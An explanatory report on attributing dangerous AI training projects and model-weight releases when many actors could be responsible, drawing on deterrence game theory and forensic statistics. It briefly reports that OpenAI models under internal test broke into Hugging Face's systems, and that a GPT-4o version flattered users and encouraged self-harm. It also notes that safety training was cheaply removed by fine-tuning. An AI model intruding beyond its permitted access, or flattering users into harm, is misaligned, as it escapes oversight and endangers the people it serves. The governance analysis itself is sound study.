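# Attributing dangerous AI projects and releases when many actors could be responsible

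## What has to be attributed, and to whom

Attribution means deciding from evidence who is responsible for an act, as police do after a burglary or governments do after a cyberattack. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the acts that matter most are training a dangerous AI system and releasing one. A government that threatens to punish either act has to know whom to punish. If only two or three organisations can build such a system, the list of suspects is short. The list grows as more states, companies and independent developers acquire the means, and also because an AI model can pass between many people and organisations after its original training.

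Suppose an anonymous new account posts a file of about one terabyte on a public file-sharing network. The file contains an AI model that can plan and carry out attacks on electricity grids, and thousands of people copy it within a day. Twelve organisations could be responsible. Three companies and two government programmes have trained models of that size. Four smaller firms held licensed copies to adapt for customers. A cloud company stored one of those copies, a website for sharing models held another in a private folder, and a foreign intelligence service had spent the year breaking into AI companies. Any of the twelve might have trained, altered, stolen or posted the model, and quite possibly more than one was involved.

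### What is in the file

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it without the developer's permission. Many companies therefore keep their weights private and let customers send requests to company servers, where staff can watch for misuse and close accounts.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

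People who download a model often alter it, merge it with another or train it further. The result is called a derivative model. Further training, called fine-tuning, needs far less computing power than the original training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. A derivative usually keeps most of its parent's numerical weights, so an investigator can compare the two models.

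Distillation is a different kind of copying, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model picks up some of the older model's abilities, but its weights need not resemble the older model's. The developer can do this as an ordinary paying customer, by sending many requests and saving the answers.

### Four questions about one file

An investigator who starts from the file has to find out four things. The first is which artefact or machine is involved, meaning what the model is, what it derives from, and which computer uploaded it. The second is which people did the work, and the third is which organisation employed or directed them. The fourth is whether a sponsor, such as a government or a wealthy client, ordered the act or paid for it.

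*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin 2016) uses a similar scheme for cyberattacks, separating the machine, the perpetrator (a person or an organisation) and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Department of Defense computer comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. Someone in Greece has taken control of her machine. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a senior operative in Russia's security service. Investigators might be able to trace the attack as far as the keyboard in Greece using technical forensics, but they would need other sources to establish who was typing. Choosing among Greece, China, the gang and Russia as the responsible party is partly a legal and political judgement.

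Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution comes in degrees, and that uncertainty is likely to grow as analysts move from technical questions to political ones. With the posted file, investigators might be almost sure that the model descends from Company A's, fairly sure that an engineer at one of the licensed firms uploaded it, and only guessing whether a foreign government paid the engineer.

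How far an attribution must go depends on its purpose. Getting one copy taken offline only requires identifying the machine it is on. A prosecutor has to identify a person or a company, while sanctions against a state require evidence about the sponsor, which is usually the hardest to get.

### Projects and releases

Projects and releases leave different traces. A project is an ongoing effort to build a model. It needs chips, electricity and staff, and somebody could still stop it. A release is complete once the weights are out, and they are then easy to copy and nobody can recall them.

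Training a frontier model, one near the limit of current ability, may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). An operation of that size is hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of monitoring methods, estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. An analysis of the power grid would reveal that demand, although a state might secretly generate as much power with reactors like those on its aircraft carriers.

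Satellite images can also help find large data centres, but they are less useful for small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. Ten megawatts corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

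Sales records are another source of evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even a secret state programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This makes it easier to attribute a large project today, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined operator might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the owner of a chip may have rented it to somebody else.

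A release needs none of this equipment. One person with a hard drive and an internet connection can post a terabyte of weights, and satellite images will not help investigators find that person. Investigators have the file, perhaps a record of the upload, and what people who had access to the weights are willing to say.

Identifying the responsible actor also does not undo what it did. In April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy of a released model. Private copies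 are also a problem because developers normally save many of them during training, and according to Barnett, verifying that all of them are gone is an unsolved problem.

Attributing a dangerous project can show a government where to intervene before any harm occurs, while attributing a release mostly helps to punish the person responsible and discourage others. The two investigations can identify different people, since whoever posted the file may have had no part in training the model. The release may also be investigated before the project, because, as Barnett warns, a government with no view into AI development might not know that a dangerous model existed until after its release.

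### The chain of possible culprits

The base developer trained the original model and chose what data to use and how to guard the weights. The fine-tuner trained it further, perhaps to remove its refusals or add a skill. The host stores the model for download or runs it for others. The compute provider supplied the chips or cloud service used to train or run it. There may also be a thief, who broke in and took the weights, or a leaker, who had legitimate access and passed them on. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and a state could be backing any of these actors.

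Most of these actors can see only a small part of the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 study of how AI companies depend on one another, adopts the term "accountability horizon" for an actor's limited view beyond the parties it has contracts with. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, but if that customer rents the capacity to others, an arrangement called nested tenancy, the company may not know the final user. The customer may also be a front company, which buys in its own name for an undisclosed party.

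Hosts have a similar difficulty. Hugging Face alone holds more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Toh and Jain observe that attribution gets weaker each time another user downloads a model, modifies it and uploads it again.

Each actor in the chain is a possible culprit, but may also hold records that help identify who was responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies harm by AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, where the agent depends on a model that a company runs on its own servers. The victim sees the harm, and the company has logs that tie each request to an account. Neither can identify the account alone, but together they often could. Chocron and colleagues hold that ordinary investigative methods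 are good enough for individual incidents, but they worry about the number of incidents, because each one takes a separate investigation across several organisations. Their argument depends on a company having logs, and someone who runs downloaded weights on private machines leaves no such record.

### Deterrence, and three ways to be wrong

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for instance, proposes that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights. Deterrence by denial works by making the act unlikely to succeed. Barnett sets out such a regime, in which governments track the production of AI chips and allow new ones to go only to monitored data centres.

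Denying violators the inputs they need can work without identifying them. A chip maker that sells only to monitored data centres obstructs every would-be violator, including those nobody suspects. But denial works mainly against projects, which need scarce inputs. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, so once the weights are public there is much less that can be withheld.

Punishing an actor usually requires identifying it. Some threats may not require this, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. Weak attribution reduces the expected penalty, which in the simplest calculation is the penalty multiplied by the chance of correctly identifying the culprit. A company that faces a $100 million fine and a one-in-four chance of being identified expects to lose $25 million. *Deterrence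 with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) starts from this calculation and builds a formal model in which the suspects also affect one another. Lin points out that attackers cannot be confident of staying hidden either, and that this risk is what makes deterrence possible.

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors.

A false alarm is the conclusion that a forbidden act took place when none did. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rise and fall in electricity use during training, but other loads with a similar cycle also set it off. Another false alarm occurred in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to simulate an attack.

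A detection failure occurs when nobody notices a forbidden act. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Perrigo reports that OpenAI's employees were unaware of it for several days. The Stuxnet worm went unrecognised for longer, damaging centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site over more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage.

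Misidentification means detecting a real act but blaming the wrong actor. With the posted file, a government would make this mistake if it recognised Company A's model and sanctioned Company A, when an engineer at a licensed firm had added the dangerous skill and posted the result. In 1998 the US Department of Defense at first attributed a series of intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In a false flag, the culprit deliberately disguises the act so that someone else takes the blame.

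Misidentification is arguably the worst of the three errors for deterrence, because it punishes an innocent party and lets the guilty one go. Adding suspects also increases the risk of this error more directly than the risk of the other two. An investigator who detects a real act cannot name the wrong culprit if only one actor could have done it, but could name any of eleven wrong ones if there are twelve suspects.

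### What each kind of evidence can show

Satellite images, power readings and chip sales can show that a large project exists, where it is and who owns the hardware, but they reveal little about a small project or about who posted a file. A provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model derives from another, can connect the file to a base model. So can a fingerprint, a feature of the weights or outputs that helps to identify a model or its origin. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods handle merged models, distillation and deliberate disguise poorly, and even a perfect match would identify the parent model without revealing who changed or posted the copy. Access logs can show which account downloaded or uploaded the weights, though a thief may have used someone else's password. Payment and company records link the account to whoever paid, but that may be a front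 company. To learn about orders and motives, investigators depend largely on employees, whistleblowers, informants and spies. Such sources can identify the sponsor when nothing else does, but a witness may be mistaken or lying, and a government that relies on a spy may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else.

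## Why each extra suspect weakens the threat to all

### The expected penalty

The expected penalty is proportional to the chance of correct attribution, so halving that chance has the same effect as halving the fine. A government can try to compensate with a larger fine, but if the chance of identifying the culprit falls from one in two to one in fifty, the fine has to be 25 times as large, and few companies could pay it.

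A government may also punish an actor that has done nothing. This weakens the threat too, because good behaviour then gives less protection. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) give a small example in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*. An offender faces a $50 fine and a 50% chance of conviction, so the expected fine is $25, and anyone who would gain more than that from the crime commits it. If courts also convict 10% of innocent people, staying honest costs an expected $5, and committing the crime costs only $20 more. People who would gain between $20 and $25 then commit it too.

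This argument works for false alarms, but misidentification is more complicated. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, points out that someone who decides against robbing a bank may still go to prison for another person's robbery, but so may someone who robs one. The risk is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that every mistaken identity also lets a guilty person go free. In their example, the chance of convicting the real offender falls from 50% to 40%, which brings the threshold back down to $20.

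Lando had considered this effect and thought it small. Even if one offence in ten led to a wrongful conviction, and 30% of those cases would otherwise have led police to the real offender, the expected sanction would change by only about three percentage points. But this estimate is for ordinary crime, where convictions usually rest on good evidence. He accepts that the effect could be larger when an offender frames somebody. He also argues that a criminal has less reason to hold back if he expects somebody else to commit the crime anyway and expects to be a suspect when that happens, although this matters only if there are few suspects.

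Dangerous AI releases look more like these exceptions than like ordinary crime. There might be a dozen suspects and little evidence to separate them, and a developer in a race could easily believe that a rival will release a similar model anyway. If the wrong developer were often blamed, public blame would also do less damage. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* argues that criminal records likewise carry less stigma when many people who have them are innocent.

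### How confidence falls as the list grows

Adding suspects makes it harder to name the right one even if the evidence is as good as before. The following example is an invented illustration and does not come from a published study. There are n suspects, and investigators start out thinking that each is equally likely to be guilty. They then find evidence that is L times as likely if the true culprit did it as if any one of the other suspects did. L is called a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the investigators' confidence in the true culprit should be

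L / (L + n − 1).

The culprit has a weight of L, each of the other n − 1 suspects has a weight of 1, and investigators' confidence is the culprit's share of the total weight. The table shows this confidence for L = 20, and the L needed for investigators to be 75% sure.

| Suspects | Confidence if L = 20 | L needed for 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 3 |
| 5 | 83% | 12 |
| 7 | 77% | 18 |
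| 8 | 74% | 21 |
| 12 | 65% | 33 |
| 20 | 51% | 57 |
| 50 | 29% | 147 |

A government that needs to be 75% sure who did it can punish the culprit when there are up to seven suspects, but not when there are eight. Once an eighth actor acquires the means, the threat of punishment no longer deters any of them, including the first seven. In reality the strength of the evidence varies from case to case, so the threat would weaken gradually as the number of suspects grows.

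Governments hold back from retaliating when they aren't certain who attacked them. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) describes Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers took US Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Chinese civilians might have done it, or another country might have framed China, and the United States did not retaliate.

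Forensic statisticians call this puzzle the island problem. In Slooten and Meester's version (*Forensic identification*, 2012), somebody on an island with N + 1 inhabitants has committed a crime. The criminal has a trait that each inhabitant has with probability p. Investigators test one inhabitant at random and find the trait. The probability that this person is guilty is 1 / (1 + Np), which is the formula above with L = 1/p and N = n − 1.

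People often overlook N, the number of other possible suspects. In a California trial in the 1960s, the prosecution estimated that only one couple in twelve million would match the witnesses' description. The jury convicted the defendants, but the verdict was later overturned, mainly because the statistical reasoning was flawed. If twelve million other couples could have committed the crime, the formula would give a probability of guilt of only 50%.

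Slooten and Meester caution that a court probably could not assume that every suspect starts out equally likely to be guilty. Suppose instead that there are 12 main suspects and 38 minor ones, each a tenth as likely to be guilty as a main suspect. If a main suspect is guilty and L = 20, investigators can be 57% confident of that suspect's guilt, compared with 29% for 50 equal suspects. Implausible suspects therefore reduce confidence much less than the same number of plausible ones.

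### A model with one defender and many attackers

How plausible a suspect an actor is depends partly on how willing it is to commit the act. Its willingness depends on how likely it is to be punished, which depends in turn on how plausible a suspect it is. Baliga and colleagues built their model to deal with this circularity. They had cyberattacks in mind, so the model has one defender and n possible attackers. For AI, the defender could be a government that has banned a certain kind of project or release, and the possible attackers would be everyone able to carry it out.

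At the start of the game, at most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender cannot see this decision, only a signal that represents all the available evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. The players know how likely each signal is after an attack by each attacker, and how likely it is if nobody attacked. One signal, the null signal, means that nothing seems to have happened. The defender then chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom.

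An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so x is the gain as a fraction of the penalty. An attack harms the defender by a fixed amount. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty attacker, but retaliating against an innocent suspect gives it y − 1, which is a loss. Only the attacker knows its own x and only the defender knows y, but everyone knows how likely the different values are.

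Each attacker attacks if x is above a cutoff:

cutoff = chance of retaliation if it attacks − chance of retaliation if nobody attacks.

For instance, if an attack would bring a 40% chance of retaliation, and false alarms bring a 5% chance when nobody has attacked, the cutoff is 0.35. An attacker that faces a $100 million penalty will attack if it expects to gain more than $35 million. False alarms lower the cutoff, just as they lowered the threshold in Garoupa and Rizzolli's example. The risk of being blamed for somebody else's attack does not affect the cutoff, because an attacker cannot change that risk by not attacking. This matches Lando's conclusion.

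The defender uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each attacker is to be guilty. If there are no false alarms, the probability that attacker i is guilty is

pᵢqᵢ / (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ).

Here p is the probability that an attacker attacks when it has the opportunity, and q is the probability that its attack would produce the signal the defender received. The q's depend on forensics and the p's on each attacker's behaviour. If all the p's are equal, and q is L times as large for the culprit as for anyone else, the formula becomes L / (L + n − 1) again. False alarms add another term to the denominator, which lowers every attacker's probability of guilt.

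The defender's expected payoff from retaliating against a suspect is y minus the probability that the suspect is innocent, so the defender retaliates when y is greater than that probability. If y is 0.25, the defender has to be at least 75% sure that the suspect is guilty, as in the table.

### Hiding behind the usual suspect

Suppose five attackers, A to E, are equally likely to attack, and L is 20. If the evidence points to B, the defender is 83% sure that B did it, and retaliates. Now A starts attacking five times as often. The defender is 96% sure when the evidence points to A, but only 71% sure when it points to B, because A is now responsible for more of the attacks that look like B's. A defender who needs 75% confidence will stop retaliating against B, and for the same reason against C, D and E, so all four can now attack without being punished, even though their own behaviour hasn't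 changed.

Baliga and colleagues prove more generally that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before, and usually more often. As an example, Baliga told Kellogg Insight that once the United States expects attacks from Russia, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

Adding a suspect has the same effect as an existing one becoming more aggressive. In the model, an actor that can't build a dangerous system is equivalent to an attacker that never attacks. If it acquires the means and sometimes uses them, it has become more aggressive, and the existing suspects have one more actor that could be blamed for their attacks.

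Attackers in Baliga and colleagues' model don't keep encouraging one another until they all attack at every opportunity. The paper proves that the model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how often each attacker attacks relative to the others. If B, C, D and E respond to A by doubling their own attacks, the defender becomes 78% sure when the evidence points to B, and starts retaliating again. Models of crime waves, by contrast, often have several equilibria, some with much more crime than others, because more crime stretches the police and makes further crime safer.

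The proof uses the same idea. Suppose there were two equilibria, one with more attacks than the other. Take the attacker whose attack rate rises by the largest proportion from the calmer equilibrium to the more violent one. In the more violent one, it would be more suspect after every signal that suggests an attack, so it would face more retaliation. But more retaliation should make it attack less often than in the calmer equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that it attacks more.

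The hiding effect also means that a government cannot safely ignore minor actors. If it blamed every attack on the most aggressive attacker, all the others could attack without fear of punishment. Baliga and colleagues show that when the evidence is equally good for everyone, aggressive attackers still attack more often than mild ones, but by less than their motives alone would suggest. This is because aggressive attackers draw more suspicion and so attack only for larger gains, while mild ones can expect some of the suspicion for their attacks to fall on others.

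Baliga and colleagues use this result to criticise the US cyber strategy of 2018, which focused on Russia and China. Neglecting other countries and groups encourages them to attack, and their attacks make Russia and China less suspect. An AI policy aimed only at the largest developers would have a similar weakness. If small firms with copies of a large developer's model can release it without much risk, the developer can more plausibly blame one of them for its own release.

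### When a longer list does no harm

The table assumes that L stays the same as the list grows. The result is very different if accuracy stays the same instead. Baliga and colleagues, in one version of their model, use a signal that points to the true attacker with a fixed probability and otherwise points to one of the other suspects at random. If the suspects are equally aggressive and there are no false alarms, the defender's confidence that the signal has identified the true attacker equals this probability, however many suspects there are. With 80% accuracy, the defender can be 80% sure of the identification with either 2 suspects or 50. A longer list has more innocent suspects, but each is less likely to be the one wrongly identified.

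Keeping accuracy at 80%, however, requires stronger evidence as the number of suspects grows. L has to be 4 with 2 suspects, 44 with 12, and 196 with 50.

Experiments on identifying who wrote a text suggest that the truth lies between these two assumptions. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a method based on three-character sequences was about 80% accurate with 2 candidates and about 11% accurate with 145. If L had stayed constant, accuracy would have fallen below 3%. A neural network's accuracy fell from 91% with 10 candidates to 72% with 250, but would have fallen to about 27% if L had stayed constant. Longer lists make identification less accurate, but by much less than the table suggests. Identifying programmers from their code may be harder. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (2017) tested three methods, whose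 accuracy fell to between 5% and 20% with several hundred candidates.

With AI models, the similarity of the candidates may matter more than their number. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model had written a text. They were right 81% of the time with eight models from different families, but only 61% to 72% of the time with two models from Meta's Llama family, where guessing would have given 50%. They did little better than chance at telling apart versions of one Llama model with slightly different amounts of fine-tuning.

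These experiments identify a model, not the people who released it, but they suggest which new suspects make attribution hardest. A company that trains its own model from scratch may be fairly easy to rule out, but one that fine-tunes the same open-weight model as the culprit is much harder. In the posted-file case, four firms held licensed copies of a company's model. Proving that the file came from that model would not distinguish between them, so L would be 1 for any two of the four until investigators found other evidence, such as access logs.

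### How well the assumptions fit AI

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender has a complete list of possible attackers. A government might have one for the largest training projects, but probably not for thefts and leaks. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects and L is 20, but there is also a one-in-five chance that the culprit is somebody else, such as a thief who used the password of one suspect, an employee, and left the same traces the employee would have left. If the employee is guilty, the government's confidence in the employee's guilt falls from 83% to 41%. Even perfect evidence clearing the other four suspects would raise it only to 44%.

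Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies how unknown actors affect a different decision, whether to strike a potential enemy first. Ten of the sixteen earlier analyses that Dam examined assumed a known set of players. Dam proves that if nothing is known about the unseen actors, the choice that looks best when they are ignored may stop being best once the probability that one of them will act passes a threshold, which is always below one half. That threshold applies to pre-emption and not to punishment, but punishment also depends on who else might be there. Unknown actors may not even have heard the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the likelihood that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word" as a central danger for AI deterrence.

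The model also allows only one attack at a time. Baliga and colleagues justify this by assuming that opportunities arise at random moments, so two almost never coincide. They add that the model still works for simultaneous attacks if each produces independent evidence and their gains and losses can be added together. Separate leaks might meet these conditions, but training projects often would not. They last for months and overlap, and investigators could confuse the traces of two projects that bought chips from the same reseller.

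A single release can also have several culprits, such as a thief who stole the weights, a fine-tuner who removed the safeguards and somebody who posted the result. This could make punishment easier, because a government can be 75% sure that each of two suspects is guilty only if both could be guilty together.

Another assumption is that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was responsible. This is reasonable for a government that wants to fine a company under its own laws, but less so for states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power can safely wait because its rival fears a second strike. But according to the paper, the first country to build controllable AGI would dominate the others so completely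 that they could not credibly threaten to strike back. If the winner's lead were smaller, retaliation might still be possible.

Even before anyone has won, states may not know which acts would bring retaliation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that states' red lines on AI are unclear and that nobody knows how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Extra suspects make no difference if a state would not retaliate even against a known culprit.

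Finally, an attacker in the model neither gains nor loses when somebody else attacks, but AI developers do affect one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that if the leader in a race to AGI fails to align its system with human goals, its rivals suffer the catastrophe too. That gives developers a reason to watch one another and report what they find, which would help with attribution. But competition could also make deterrence harder. A company that expects a rival to release a powerful model could have an incentive to release its own first, even if the government were certain to identify whoever was responsible.

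## When better evidence helps deterrence and when it backfires

Baliga and colleagues show that better evidence often strengthens a threat of retaliation, but not always. In their model, some improvements in evidence can only reduce attacks. Others can make the defender less willing to retaliate, which encourages attacks.

These results assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A government that improves its methods in secret can only gain, because its retaliation becomes more accurate and attackers don't react, but the improvement doesn't deter anyone while it stays secret.

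### Improvements that always help

Baliga and colleagues' general test is to hold every attacker's behaviour fixed and work out how the new evidence would change each attacker's cutoff, the extra risk of retaliation that an attack brings. If no cutoff falls, no attacker will attack more often. The hiding effect then helps the defender, because when one attacker becomes more cautious, the others become more suspect.

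Reducing false alarms passes this test. Suppose a company breaks a ban on large training runs a quarter of the time. A power monitor raises an alarm in 75% of cases with a violation and 25% of cases without one. After an alarm, the government can be only 50% sure that the company broke the ban. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 10%, the government can be 71% sure, so it is more willing to punish. The company also has more reason to obey, since obeying now rarely leads to punishment.

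Better detection also helps if it is independent of identification, meaning the newly detected attacks are as easy to trace as the others. Each clue then points to the same suspects in the same proportions as before, but a smaller share of alarms are false. Doubling the detection rate raises the defender's confidence after an alarm as much as halving the false alarm rate would.

Missing an attack can be better for deterrence than misidentifying the attacker. Suppose that hobbyists sometimes leak models that look like a large company's, and the government never has enough evidence to punish them. Detecting these leaks does not deter the hobbyists, but it makes the government less sure that the company is responsible when it does leak a model. If the government couldn't see the hobbyists' leaks, it could punish the company with more confidence, and the hobbyists would be no bolder. Baliga and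 colleagues make the same argument about the teenagers whose 1998 intrusions US officials blamed on Iraq. If such mistakes make the United States unwilling to respond to real Iraqi attacks, it would be better off unable to detect the teenagers. A government might still want to know about a leak so that it can warn people.

### Better detection with worse identification

In Baliga and colleagues' first counterexample, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Israel, Saudi Arabia or neither gets an opportunity to attack, with equal probability. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Its detection then improves so that it misses none, but the attacks it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks.

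| | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In 4/5 of Israel's opportunities to attack and 1/2 of Saudi Arabia's, the country has so much to gain that no threat will stop it. In the rest, Israel would gain half as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation, and Saudi Arabia a quarter as much. Before the improvement, Iran can be 76% sure that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli, and certain that one that looks Saudi is Saudi. Iran retaliates in both cases, which deters both countries when they have less to gain, so Israel attacks in 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 1/2.

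After the improvement, an attack that looks Saudi has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel falls to 62%, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. In the new equilibrium, Israel and Saudi Arabia always attack and Iran never retaliates.

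In an AI version of Baliga and colleagues' example, a government might ban releases of a certain kind of model, with a large developer in Israel's place and a small firm in Saudi Arabia's. The government misses a third of the developer's forbidden releases because they circulate only in private forums. It hires investigators who find the missed releases, but forum users have already fine-tuned these copies on data that the small firm also uses, so they look like the small firm's work. With the same numbers as in the original example, the government then punishes nobody.

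The collapse depends partly on how sure the government wants to be before it punishes anyone. By the same calculation, if 60% confidence were enough, the government would still punish the developer for releases that look like the developer's, and only the small firm would escape punishment.

### When a missing fingerprint looks like innocence

The second counterexample has only one possible attacker, so the defender is unsure only about whether an attack took place. In an AI version, a government has forbidden a company to release its model, and sometimes a model that behaves like the company's appears online. It might be a forbidden release or a false alarm, meaning an unrelated model that happens to be similar.

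Suppose a lookalike of a company's model appears after 3/4 of forbidden releases, and 1/4 of the time when the company has released nothing. The company's gain from a release is a third of the penalty, and the government is willing to punish if it is at least 50% sure that the company released the model. In equilibrium, the company releases its model 1/4 of the time, which makes the government exactly 50% sure when it sees a lookalike. The government punishes the company 2/3 of the times it sees one.

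Investigators then discover a fingerprint that only the company's models carry. Fine-tuning often erases it, so they find it after only a quarter of forbidden releases. Another half of releases produce a lookalike without the fingerprint, and the government still misses the remaining quarter. The government is certain and always punishes when investigators find the fingerprint. If they find a lookalike without it, the government's confidence that the company is responsible is now 40% rather than 50%, because a release by the company might well have carried the fingerprint. If the company behaved as before, the government would no longer punish in these cases.

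The certain punishment is too rare to deter the company, so the company releases more often, until the government is again 50% sure that the company is responsible for a lookalike without the fingerprint. The perfect clue therefore raises the rate of forbidden releases from 1/4 to 1/3. It also lowers an innocent company's risk of punishment from 1/6 to 1/12, but Baliga and colleagues conclude that the defender is still worse off if an attack does enough damage.

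Bueno de Mesquita (2019), in *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, calls this "chasing too much certainty". It is most dangerous when the government was already willing to punish without the new clue. If the government had never punished on resemblance alone, a fingerprint could only have made punishment more likely.

### Promising in advance

The fingerprint does harm only because the government can't ignore its absence. If the government could commit to punishing lookalikes as often as it did before the discovery, the company would have no reason to release more. But punishment can't prevent a release that has already happened, so the government will be tempted to consider only whether it has the right culprit.

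Baliga and colleagues also study a defender that can commit to a policy in advance, for example through a military doctrine with penalties for commanders who depart from it. No attacker attacks more often than it would without the commitment. The defender promises to retaliate more than it would otherwise want to after some kinds of evidence, especially the clearest, but sometimes less after ambiguous evidence.

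In their example, strong evidence is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while ambiguous evidence is equally likely either way. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, and the attacker takes every opportunity. The best commitment is to retaliate 3/4 of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The attacker then takes only half of its opportunities. Giving up retaliation after ambiguous evidence does not weaken deterrence, because the attacker was equally likely to face that retaliation whether or not it attacked.

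But when a threat succeeds in making attacks rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, and the threat becomes harder to carry out. In this example, the probability of guilt after strong evidence falls from 75% to 50%, so the defender must retaliate as promised in cases where it would rather not.

Baliga and colleagues reject proposals to hold a government responsible for every cyberattack launched from its territory, because location alone is weak evidence. A rule that punished a country for any dangerous model uploaded from its territory would have the same weakness. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses threats to sabotage AI projects, argues that deterrence needs a credible will to act and clearly communicated red lines that states can monitor. The results on commitment suggest drawing those lines where a violation would leave strong evidence.

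They also suggest aiming threats at the most deterrable actors, who may not be the most aggressive. An actor is deterrable if its attacks are easy to attribute and a little more risk would change its behaviour. Suppose a small AI firm's gain from a forbidden release is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 50% of the penalty, while a foreign intelligence service would always gain more than 90%. Raising the cutoff from 0.35 to 0.40 for both would stop a quarter of the firm's possible releases and none of the intelligence service's. Deterring the firm also makes the intelligence service's releases easier to attribute, because there is one fewer plausible suspect.

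### Weaker and stronger sanctions

Baliga and colleagues show that a government with only a severe sanction can weaken deterrence by adding a milder one for uncertain cases. In their model, each sanction harms the culprit, benefits the government when it punishes the right actor, and harms the government when it punishes the wrong one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can ban a company from selling AI services, and will do so if it is at least 75% sure the company is guilty. It then gains the power to impose a fine that costs the company a fifth as much as a ban. A wrongful fine also harms the government less than a wrongful ban, so the government will fine a company if it is at least 60% sure, and will prefer a fine to a ban until it is 90% sure. If the evidence usually makes it 65% sure, the fine strengthens deterrence, because these companies previously went unpunished.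 If the evidence usually makes it 80% sure, the fine replaces the ban, and most guilty companies lose only a fifth as much as before. In that case, the government might do better to rule out fines in advance.

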